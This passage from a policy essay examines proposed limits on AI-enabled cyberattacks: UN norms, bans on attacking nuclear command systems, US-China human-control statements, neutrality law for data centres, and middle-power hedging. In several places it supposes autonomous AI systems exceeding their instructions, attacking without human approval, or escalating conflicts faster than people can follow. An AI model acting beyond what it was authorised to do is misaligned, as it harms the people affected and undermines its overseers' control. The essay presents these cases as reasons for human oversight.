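From 2021 to 2025 a working group open to all UN members continued this work. It set up a global directory of contacts so that officials could find their counterparts during an incident. In July 2025 its members adopted by consensus a final report that kept the eleven norms and created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. They did not settle whether states need a binding treaty, which Russia wants, or exactly how existing law applies.

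The Global Mechanism's first year is 2026. The working group's report called for an organisational session by March and a plenary session each year after that. It also provided for two smaller groups, one to discuss particular security problems and the other to help countries with weaker defences. The mechanism decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new norm, and a quick UN ban on AI-enabled attacks is unlikely. But a small country such as Midland has a seat there, unlike in talks between Washington and Beijing.

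### Nuclear command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications systems warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. A ban on AI-enabled attacks against these systems would cover far fewer targets than the infrastructure norm, but they may be the most dangerous targets to attack. If Southland's early-warning network suddenly stopped working, its leaders might think a nuclear strike was on its way and launch their own missiles while they still could. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made a related proposal on nuclear systems in 2025.

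This ban would also provide a little of the reassurance that the pledge against domination aims for, because Northland would be giving up one of the tools it would need for a disarming first strike. But a government that had decided on a first strike would hardly worry about breaking a rule on cyber operations. The ban would do more to prevent accidents, and to restrain a commander who wants to probe the other side's systems in a crisis without meaning to start a nuclear war.

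A ban on attacking nuclear command systems would leave Northland free to attack banks, power grids and ordinary military networks. If the ban covered only AI-enabled attacks, human hackers could still attack nuclear command systems, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that exception.

Spying is a harder problem. An intruder who is only copying data from a command system looks much like one preparing to disable it, so a ban that exempted espionage would leave much of the danger in place. But intelligence agencies on both sides badly want to know what the other side's nuclear forces are doing.

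The two countries would also have to agree on which systems count. Some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Southland would gain by declaring all its radars part of its nuclear system, while Northland would prefer a short list. A precise list could also help an attacker find these systems.

### A human decision before an attack

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) pairs an American proposal by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes what each of them wants.

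Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might then struggle to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines under which AI must not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons and must not autonomously attack nuclear command systems. Jiang would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. The proposal includes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

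Jiang's protections for infrastructure might go further than Sisson's rule if they forbid all attacks on a hospital network, not just unsupervised ones. The two proposals are more similar on nuclear command systems. Both limit what a machine may do by itself, and as Baptista and Chen describe them, neither would forbid an attack that a general had approved. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

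A human-control rule is therefore different from abstention. If Northland abstains from attacking Southland's nuclear command systems, nobody in Northland may order such an attack. If Northland only promises human control, its president may still order one, with AI agents to plan and carry it out. The table shows how each rule applies to some possible operations, on a strict reading of "peaceful" and assuming that the two countries are at peace.

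| What Northland does | Peaceful use only | No attacks on critical infrastructure | No AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command | Human decision first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents copy files from a ministry | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An officer approves an AI attack on a power grid | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI system attacks the power grid without approval | Forbidden | Forbidden, if Northland intended the damage | Allowed | Forbidden |
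| An officer approves an AI attack on nuclear command | Forbidden | Depends on what counts as critical | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An AI system attacks nuclear command without approval | Forbidden | Depends on what counts as critical | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Human hackers attack nuclear command without AI | Forbidden | Depends on what counts as critical | Allowed | Allowed |

Even the last column is ambiguous, because a person can approve an attack in different ways. An officer might check every step the agents propose, approve a list of targets and leave the method to the agents, or tell them to weaken Southland's air defences and let them choose the targets. Under the last approach, the officer may not know that one of the radars also feeds Southland's nuclear warning system. All three could count as human control unless the two countries agree on a definition, so Jiang's request for one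 matters more than it may seem.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow commitment does not stop either country from using AI to advise on a nuclear decision or to attack the other's command systems. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom Baptista and Chen cite, considers the agreement an important point of convergence, but also sees signs that both countries are expanding their use of AI in nuclear and related systems.

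In September 2026, under President Donald Trump, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the United States and China could notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that they made the proposal in New York, at a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations. It was the first only under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier.

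Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Their texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" in both places. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

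The difference in names could matter. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, although most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text did not adopt it. If an ordinary AI agent from Northland damaged a bank in Southland, officials would need to know whether to report it as an "SI incident".

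Lonergan quotes the Chinese account of the meeting, in which Xi took the position that AI "must be kept under human control". The account also included a call for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The principle of human control is broad enough that it could cover anything from a chatbot to a missile.

Few details of the channel were public in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted prompt notice of serious incidents and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models, but gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts. A week later, before the November talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or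 what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the talks took place as a separate event.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the understanding in three slightly different ways in an interview with Reuters' account carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

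The first of these rules would cover even a routine choice about which network to scan, while the other two cover only large operations. An AI-enabled intrusion in peacetime might not count as a major military operation, and an intelligence agency might carry it out instead of the armed forces. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it could describe a person who watches the attack on a screen but can't stop it.

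In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. The article does not mention military decisions or present human control as something the two leaders agreed on, although it does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi may well have accepted what Bessent described, but a Chinese official could later cite this article to deny it.

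Trump gave another version in an NBC interview. He said it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that the two leaders had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could hold the technology back.

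Nothing firmer seems to have followed. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi should have another chance to do so in mid-December, when both are due at the G20 summit in Miami.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the two countries have progressed from statements about nuclear launches in 2024 to statements about military decisions more generally in 2026. But unlike their 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft, none of these statements names a kind of cyber operation that either country will give up.

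The American side, at least, treats human control and all-out competition as compatible. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, Bessent called an American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

### Confidence-building or arms control

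Lonergan argues that people should judge the new dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that accidental or unintended escalation is less likely. The dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they have no enforcement or verification.

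In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. Neither side gave up any missiles under the agreement. An AI incident channel would apply the same idea to software. Software malfunctions far more often than nuclear weapons do, so officials would need a reporting threshold to keep trivial reports from filling the channel.

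Lonergan's distinction seems right, and it also applies to the Shenzhen understanding. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions limits how each country uses its forces, so it is a little more than a hotline. But the two sides have published no common text, and nobody has proposed a way to check whether they keep the promise.

A ban on some AI cyber operations has some advantages over an arms control treaty. The United States and China can adopt it without first agreeing on who is ahead or what to count. Both governments are wary of anything that might slow them down. Trump has warned that broad restraints could hand China an advantage, and Baptista and Chen report that Beijing regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. A measure that doesn't restrict the wider competition avoids both objections.

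The talks are oddly arranged, though. China's foreign ministry has an arms control department well suited to run them, since it already handles AI alongside nuclear weapons. Washington has no single equivalent. The new AI dialogue grew out of trade consultations, and the main American spokesman on military AI has been the Treasury secretary. The two armed forces have their own crisis communication group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). If an AI system set off a military crisis, military officers would probably need to join finance officials in the discussions.

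### Why narrow rules may still be worth having

The most persuasive argument for a human-control rule is that automated systems can escalate a conflict faster than people can follow. In Jiang's scenario, one country's defensive system responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country's system classifies this response as an attack and retaliates, and the exchange escalates before anyone understands how it started, even though neither government wanted a fight. If a person had to approve the retaliation, they might at least ask what had happened.

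The wording would have to cover Jiang's example, however. Sisson's rule concerns the authority to initiate attacks, and the designers of the defensive system would say it was only responding. A useful rule would cover automatic responses that reach into the other country's networks, but let a system block traffic or disconnect its own machines without human approval. Waiting for approval to take those steps would leave defenders too slow to stop an attack.

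Another argument is that states have their own reasons to keep a human-control rule, since no president wants a machine to start a war without permission. This makes the rule much easier to believe than a pledge to give up overwhelming power. The obvious objection is that the rule adds nothing if both countries would keep people in charge anyway.

Whether a country keeps people in charge or hands the decision to machines depends on what it expects the other country to do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Northland and Southland each get a payoff of 10 if both keep people in charge and 4 if both hand the decision to machines. If only one hands it over, that country gets 7 because it can strike faster, and the other gets 0. Northland does best to keep people in charge if it thinks Southland will too. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, it expects 5 from keeping people in charge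 and 5.5 from handing the decision to machines, so it hands the decision over. At 60%, it expects 6 and 5.8, so it keeps people in charge.

Here even a modest promise could help without a penalty, because it only has to move Northland's estimate past about 0.57. But if the country that hands over alone would get 12 instead of 7, Northland would do better to hand over regardless of what it believed about Southland, and the promise would fail. The first set of numbers is plausible for nuclear launches, where a small gain in speed is hardly worth the risk of losing control. That set is less certain to fit cyber operations, because a fast attack can do a lot of damage before the defenders react, and the attacker may think it can tolerate occasional mistakes.

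If both sides trusted the rule, it could also make accidental attacks more dangerous. If Southland believed that Northland never let machines attack by themselves, it would assume that any attack from Northland was deliberate. If a machine then attacked without orders, Southland might respond more harshly than it would have without the rule. The rule therefore needs the incident channel, so that Northland can quickly and credibly tell Southland that it did not order the attack.

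Existing hotlines have a discouraging record. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the Chinese balloon crisis in February 2023. Freeman thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response. That may take days, but an AI incident could leave the two governments only minutes to respond.

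This weakens the case for the channel but may not defeat it. Leaders could agree in advance on a standard first message, which a duty officer could send without asking anyone. It might say only that something unusual had happened and that an investigation was under way. Regular meetings could also make officials more willing to use the channel. A rival would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also have good reason to call it an accident.

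Narrow rules could also do some harm. Governments might treat a short list of forbidden targets as permission to attack everything else, or talk about human control to avoid discussing actual limits. These risks are a reason to word the rules carefully and keep the broader infrastructure norm alongside them. They are a weaker reason to have no rules, since the great powers already attack targets that no rule mentions.

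A human-control rule cannot protect countries outside the rivalry. A Northland officer could carefully review a plan to attack Southland through the data centre in Midland, understand that Midland's hospitals would lose their computers, and still approve it.

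## The case for states that want to stay out of the contest

Midland could protest that this attack violated its neutrality, and it would have a good legal case if Northland and Southland were at war. Countries like Midland want the competitors to leave their networks alone in wartime and not to make them choose a side in peacetime. The law of neutrality helps with the wartime problem, although it was written with telegraphs and munitions convoys in mind. It does little about peacetime pressure, so these countries depend on their bargaining power to resist it.

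### Does the old law reach computer networks?

Some lawyers doubt that neutrality still imposes duties. *Mandatory Neutrality Law* (Tang, 2026) describes two grounds for this view: that the UN Charter's system of collective security leaves no room for mandatory neutrality, and that states have stopped practising it. *Territorial Sovereignty and Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Heintschel von Heinegg, 2013) disputes this view, pointing out that some neutral governments that helped one side in a war tried to hide it, while others went to great lengths to justify themselves. They would probably not have done so if they thought the law no longer applied.

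Both sides can cite the British military manual. *The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin, 2026) quotes its statement that the Charter has superseded the traditional law "to a large extent", while Heintschel von Heinegg cites the manual as recognising that the law is still valid.

If the law survives, extending it to networks is easier than it may seem. Heintschel von Heinegg accepts that cyberspace as a whole belongs to nobody, but points out that it runs on equipment in some state's territory. A state keeps its sovereignty over a server connected to the internet. The law therefore protects a server in Midland, whoever owns it, much as it protects a warehouse there.

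Not every government agrees. Russia and China have resisted applying the law of war in cyberspace. In 2021 Cordey and Kohler knew of no case in which a state had publicly claimed that a cyber operation violated its neutrality. The evidence for the rules below is mostly government statements and expert manuals, so it is hard to know how states would behave if following the rules went against their interests.

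### Attacks from, through and into a neutral country

The law is clearest about attacks launched from neutral territory. In the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Neutrality*, France and Switzerland both say that a belligerent may not conduct cyber operations from installations in a neutral country or take over a neutral's computers to do so, and Romania also rules out launching attacks from neutral infrastructure. If Northland's hackers attacked an enemy from servers in neutral Midland, Northland would be breaking the law as all three countries interpret it.

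Attacks that only pass through a neutral state's networks are harder to judge. Since nobody chooses the route that packets of data take across the internet, Heintschel von Heinegg thinks a belligerent could hardly keep an attack from crossing neutral territory. France considers such routing lawful if it has no effect on the neutral state, and Austria and the Czech Republic take similar views. Denmark seems stricter, assuming in its military manual that belligerents may not use infrastructure in neutral territory for acts of war.

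An attack can also spill over into a neutral state. Suppose Northland releases malicious code to stop Southland's trains, and it spreads to Midland's hospitals. France says belligerents must refrain from causing harmful effects to infrastructure in neutral territory. Costa Rica limits this duty to harm that the attacker could reasonably expect. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, international experts agreed that foreseeable spillover may breach neutrality, but wanted to judge each case on its merits. They doubted that states would call off an otherwise lawful attack because of trivial effects in a neutral state.

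The United States has taken a narrower view of what neutrals can expect. In a 1995 case about nuclear weapons, it told the International Court of Justice that inviolability had never meant that neutrals would feel "none of the effects of war". If Midland's hospitals lost their computers, it would have a strong legal claim under the French view but might have none under the American one.

Heintschel von Heinegg's ban on harmful interference covers anything that stops a neutral's systems from working properly, but not mere intrusion, because international law does not prohibit espionage. Northland could therefore read Midland's files throughout the war without breaching Midland's neutrality, though it might still violate Midland's sovereignty.

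### The telegraph rule

The most relevant rule from 1907 lets a neutral state leave its cables open to belligerents, provided it treats both sides alike. Article 8 of Hague Convention V also applies this rule to wireless equipment and to equipment the state itself owns. A neutral that restricts access must also make sure that private companies apply the restriction to both sides.

Lawyers dispute whether this rule covers attack traffic. Those who think it does argue that packets travel over cables as telegrams did, and that the rule describes the equipment, not the content of the messages. A neutral also can't easily tell an attack from a video call. Opponents argue that a telegram could order an attack but could not shut down a power station. Cordey and Kohler note that some scholars see certain cyberattacks as closer to weapons than to communications because of their effects. If those scholars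 are right, the ban on moving munitions across neutral territory might apply. France says this ban concerns only physical transit.

Israel expressed a more basic doubt in 2021, when Roy Schöndorf set out its perspective. He concluded that it was unclear whether the rule that neutral territory is inviolable applies in cyberspace, and how it would work there. He reasoned from the existing rules on neutral territory, which are stricter on land than at sea and let each neutral state decide for itself whether to admit military aircraft.

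| Published position | Attacks from neutral territory | Attacks routed through it | Harm to neutral networks | What the neutral must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (2021) | Forbidden | No specific rule, but a state can't close off data traffic as it can airspace | Forbidden in principle | Prevent use of its territory, and specifically of its military networks |
| Netherlands (2019) | A neutral may impede them | Not addressed | Not addressed | Give both sides equal access and stay vigilant |
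| France (2019) | Forbidden | Allowed if the neutral feels no effect | Forbidden | Prevent use of its infrastructure, except for communication |
| Romania (2021) | Forbidden | Not addressed | Forbidden | Not addressed |
| Israel (2021) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not addressed |

France's approach to routing seems the most sensible. If merely carrying a warring country's data counted as a breach of neutrality, most well-connected countries would commit one whenever two others fought a cyberwar, and they could do little to prevent it. But the comparison with a telegraph cable is much weaker when a neutral country's server is used to select targets rather than just pass data along.

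### What a neutral must know and do

Governments disagree about how hard a neutral state must look for hostile use of its networks. Costa Rica says a neutral must not knowingly allow belligerents to use its infrastructure for hostile purposes. It interprets "knowingly" to include what the state should have known, but expects the state to use only the means reasonably available to it. Austria similarly expects a neutral to stop activities of which it "has become or should have become aware". It adds that a state would need excessive monitoring to know everything happening on its networks at all times, and that this might violate human rights.

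The Dutch position is more demanding. The Netherlands holds that protecting neutrality requires constant vigilance, sound intelligence and a permanent scanning capability, and gives the example of botnets, groups of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Under Austria's approach, Midland could perhaps wait for a credible warning before acting. Under the Dutch approach, it would search for the botnet itself, and would need the staff and legal powers to do so.

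Switzerland emphasises a neutral's duty to keep belligerents off the networks its own military controls. This duty is easier to meet because those networks are usually closed to the public anyway. This position does not settle how closely a neutral must watch a private company's servers.

A neutral must also be careful about the help it gives. Cordey and Kohler suggest that a government might breach its duty to abstain if it gave a belligerent attack code or details of undisclosed software flaws. If Midland sends Northland weekly warnings about cyber threats in peacetime, continuing them after war breaks out could give Northland an unfair advantage. Cordey and Kohler propose agreeing in advance on clauses that suspend such routine cooperation when it threatens neutrality.

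### A data centre in a neutral country

Suppose Northland and Southland are at war, and Northland's army rents servers in Midland's data centre to run an AI model that selects targets in Southland. The same building still serves Midland's hospitals.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) writes that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces find and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon after. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence that any military was using these sites. It also argues that Iran's wider bombardment had already started an armed conflict with both host countries, so the strikes were not a clean test of neutrality law.

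The hosting arrangement has a precedent too. An Israeli military intelligence unit reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI language model. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in October 2025.

Midland's government might describe Northland's contract as ordinary trade. A neutral need not stop its companies from selling guns to a belligerent, so requiring it to stop them from renting out computers seems odd. If cloud servers count as communications equipment, the telegraph rule would also support Midland. But the server, unlike an exported gun, is used for military work on neutral soil for as long as the war lasts. France's exception covers only communication, and choosing targets is more than that. If Midland's government owned the data centre, the exemption for private trade would not apply.

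Southland might instead call the servers a forbidden military installation. Article 3 of Convention V bars belligerents from building wireless stations or "other apparatus" in neutral territory to communicate with belligerent forces. It also bars them from using a station that they built there before the war for purely military purposes, unless the station was open for public messages. Heintschel von Heinegg infers that a belligerent may not use its own cyber infrastructure in neutral territory for military purposes, regardless of when it was built.

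This would fit a locked hall of Northland's own servers that sends target lists to its artillery. It would fit a public cloud badly, because a company owns the machines and anyone can rent them. A hall the company built solely for Northland's army would fall between the two. Kudrin argues that a peacetime agreement does not excuse a Gulf state that lets an American base on its territory support attacks in wartime. By the same reasoning, Midland could not excuse a dedicated hall on the grounds that the contract was signed before the war.

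Even if the contract and the building are lawful, Midland may have a duty to stop this use. The clearest support is the Czech Republic's 2024 position, under which a neutral may not allow a belligerent to use any cyber infrastructure in its territory for military purposes, apart from openly accessible public networks such as the internet. Selecting targets is a military purpose. The cloud company could reply that its service is also open to the public, but the exception seems to cover carrying data, not processing it.

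The best reading seems to be that Midland must stop it. Neutral territory is not supposed to become a base for one side's operations, and Southland suffers just as much wherever Northland picks its targets. But none of the positions that CCDCOE collects mentions AI, and a government could reasonably argue that nothing harmful leaves Midland except a list of coordinates. That argument would fail if the model carried out cyberattacks itself, because the attacks would come directly from neutral territory.

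It is also hard to know how a data centre is being used. Outsiders can seldom find out which services one hosts, according to Just Security. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer quoted in The Intercept (2026), says the legality of striking a data centre depends on whether it is really serving military operations "at the specific moment". Northland could move its model to another country before Midland finished investigating Southland's complaint.

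Before a war starts, Midland could reduce the problem by banning military work for any belligerent on its commercial servers. The ban would have to apply to both Northland and Southland. If a company acting alone dropped only Northland's army as a customer, and cloud servers counted as telegraph equipment, Midland might have to make the company drop Southland's army as well.

A promise by Northland not to run military systems on neutral soil would work better in one respect, because Northland knows what it is running. The promise might be fairly easy to keep for stored data. According to Just Security, the United States already requires its military cloud contractors to keep data in the country or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorises an exception. The promise would be harder to keep for AI that must respond quickly, since sending data to distant servers causes delays.

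For Midland, much depends on whether the great powers would keep that promise. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that militaries may rely on cloud systems spread across neutral countries, which could draw strikes far from the fighting. An attacker might not wait for proof of military use. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes how, after the March strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that covered the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other American technology companies. Midland might meet all its legal obligations and still lose its data centre because of who owns it.

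### Can middle powers avoid choosing a supplier?

In peacetime, Midland worries more about access to AI than about missiles. It can't build the best models or the chips that run them, so it has to get them from countries that can.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that middle powers, meaning advanced economies such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe, may have little room to choose their own path. Their options depend on what Washington and Beijing decide they are racing for. If both see AI mainly as a weapon, they will share their best systems only with a trusted circle, and a middle power will have to pick a patron. If both mainly want to sell AI, a middle power can buy from either as long as it has a good source of income.

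The hardest case for middle powers is one where the United States restricts its best systems while China offers slightly weaker ones cheaply to everyone. A country must then choose between expensive access to the best systems and cheaper access to weaker ones. If the best systems later prove essential for security, it may be too late for a country that chose China to switch.

Events since then resemble this mixture. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes two rival groupings. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. The American official behind Pax Silica had said in January that he did not want a "purity test" for partners, but a draft letter to partners,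 which Reuters saw, warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

Washington has also shown that it can cut off foreign customers' access to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US nationals, though it later lifted the order.

Wong and colleagues still think the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, can use both American and Chinese technology to a surprising degree. Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, while Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have stayed out. Even so, a data centre campus on the Indonesian island of Batam is due to start running 170,000 accelerators from the American company Nvidia in early 2027. Malaysia's former trade minister has said neutrality includes access to chips from both Nvidia and China's Huawei.

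A made-up example shows when buying from both sides makes sense. Suppose Northland's AI is worth 100 a year to Midland and Southland's is worth 80. Midland can use only one at a time, and keeping the other ready costs 10. If there is a 20% chance that Northland cuts Midland off, relying on Northland alone is worth 80 on average. Keeping both is worth 90 in a normal year and 70 after a cut-off, or 86 on average, so Midland should keep both.

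Northland can change this by punishing countries that keep both. If Midland's dealings with Southland raised the chance of a cut-off above 50%, the value of keeping both would fall below 80, and Midland would do better to rely on Northland alone. A threat like the one in the draft letter could therefore work without Northland cutting anyone off, as long as Midland believed it.

### How much leverage do they have?

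The more optimistic view is that great powers also need the countries in between. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls some of them "technological swing states", meaning countries with real technical capacity that can still deal with both sides. Tran argues that they gain influence because nobody fully understands advanced AI systems or can easily check a rival's claims about them, which makes audits and certificates from a trusted country in between more valuable.

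South Korea gains leverage by delaying and hedging. It is an American ally and a major producer of memory chips, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted exports of chip equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different issues and offers AI governance standards that many of them can accept. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. For example, it used its 2023 G20 presidency to give development and inclusion more priority on the agenda.

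These examples show that the three countries have influence, but not much independence. The Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke South Korea's waivers. Tran also argues that South Korea's top-tier status under an American framework for chip exports partly protects it, but AI Frontiers notes that Washington has rescinded that framework. Tran acknowledges that the three countries may not have followed deliberate strategies, and does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage. Midland, with one data centre and no chip industry, would have far less to bargain with than South Korea.

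Governments can also present their technology policy as impartial to keep some freedom of action. Bruni (2026) calls this "technological neutrality". In *Hedging through discursive strategies*, Bruni used official documents from 2015 to 2024 and 79 interviews to study how officials in Malaysia and Indonesia do this.

Malaysian officials openly present neutrality as an economic advantage. In 2024 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim offered the country as "the most neutral and non-aligned location for semiconductor production". Officials discuss trade separately from security, so that buying Chinese or American technology looks like a business decision. Several interviewees said policymakers think Malaysia has five to ten years to profit from the rivalry and move into more advanced work.

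Indonesian officials rarely describe their country's approach as technologically neutral in public, though several did so in private. They rely instead on the older doctrine of a "free and active" foreign policy. They increasingly treat dependence on foreign technology as a security problem and want more production at home. Bruni shows that two countries under similar pressure can talk about neutrality quite differently, but leaves open whether such talk gives them any real power.

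Malaysia's recent experience gives some reason to doubt that states can stay neutral. Kuik (2026), in *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, points to "poison pill provisions" in Malaysia's October 2025 trade agreement with the United States. These may let Washington unilaterally end Malaysia's neutrality and prevent Malaysia from forming close ties with China. Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector* quotes Malaysia's foreign minister saying in 2025 that the space for neutrality "is shrinking". It argues that a country's total trade can look balanced while particular industries depend heavily on one side.

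Middle powers can probably avoid committing exclusively to one side for now, especially if they have something both sides want. They are less likely to avoid it for the most advanced models, which a supplier can withdraw at any time. An openly released model that a country has already downloaded is safer from withdrawal, although the country still needs chips to run it.

Buying from both sides in peacetime also does not make a country legally neutral. If Midland attracted data centres from both Northland and Southland, it would gain customers and some bargaining power. In a war between the two, it might have to stop both armies from using servers it can't inspect.

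## The case against abstaining

Many officials and some researchers think Northland should make few of these promises, or none. One objection is that the promises would give a less scrupulous rival an advantage. Another is that offensive cyber operations are too useful to give up. Some also argue that peace may depend on the threat of attacks that a general cyber ban would forbid. Each objection is convincing against some promises but weak against others.

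### Leaving the advantage to a rival

According to the competition argument, if both countries would gain from using AI aggressively, a country that holds back alone falls behind. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, made a version of this argument to Congress in April (*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, 2026). She expects the countries that adopt AI first to gain an advantage even over fast followers. She also warns that adversaries want to use AI "for asymmetric gain across our free and open society", which suggests that an open country has more to lose if its rivals are the only ones attacking.

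The White House promised in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) to adopt AI agents quickly for both network defence and disruption. In November, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, EconoTimes reported.

American officials can point to China's plans as a reason not to abstain. In March 2026 China's legislature passed the country's fifteenth five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the plan's pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced technologies. According to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026), the plan treats technological dominance as a core goal of national security. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises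 "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems.

China's five-year plan is weaker evidence of a race for superintelligence. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* notes that Beijing prioritizes spreading practical AI through the economy and doesn't focus only on the most advanced research. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that the plan is China's first since the United States and its partners restricted exports of advanced chips. Washington and Beijing can therefore each cite the other's conduct as a reason to compete harder.

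American officials have another reason for suspicion. Russia first proposed a binding cyber agreement in 1998, and James Lewis, who wrote the RUSI commentary, thinks Russia wanted to constrain the United States in a technology where Russia was far behind. A country in the lead may suspect that any rival that proposes abstention is trying to catch up.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that racing can weaken the country that races. He criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race. That belief makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow innovation, and the extra speed improves security more than the loss of oversight harms it.

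Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country racing for the lead could permanently give up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. Clear rules can attract investment because companies know what is expected of them. Without oversight, dangerous abilities such as help with making biological weapons would spread more easily, including to that country's enemies.

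Sutton's own testimony partly supports the point about leads. She cites a February 2026 report from Google that hostile hackers were using its AI model, Gemini, at every stage of their operations. But Abiri is defending safety rules, not cyber abstention, and a country could regulate its AI companies strictly while still hacking its rivals. A small gap in performance also doesn't guarantee a small gap in military use, and AI that speeds up AI research might widen the gap again.

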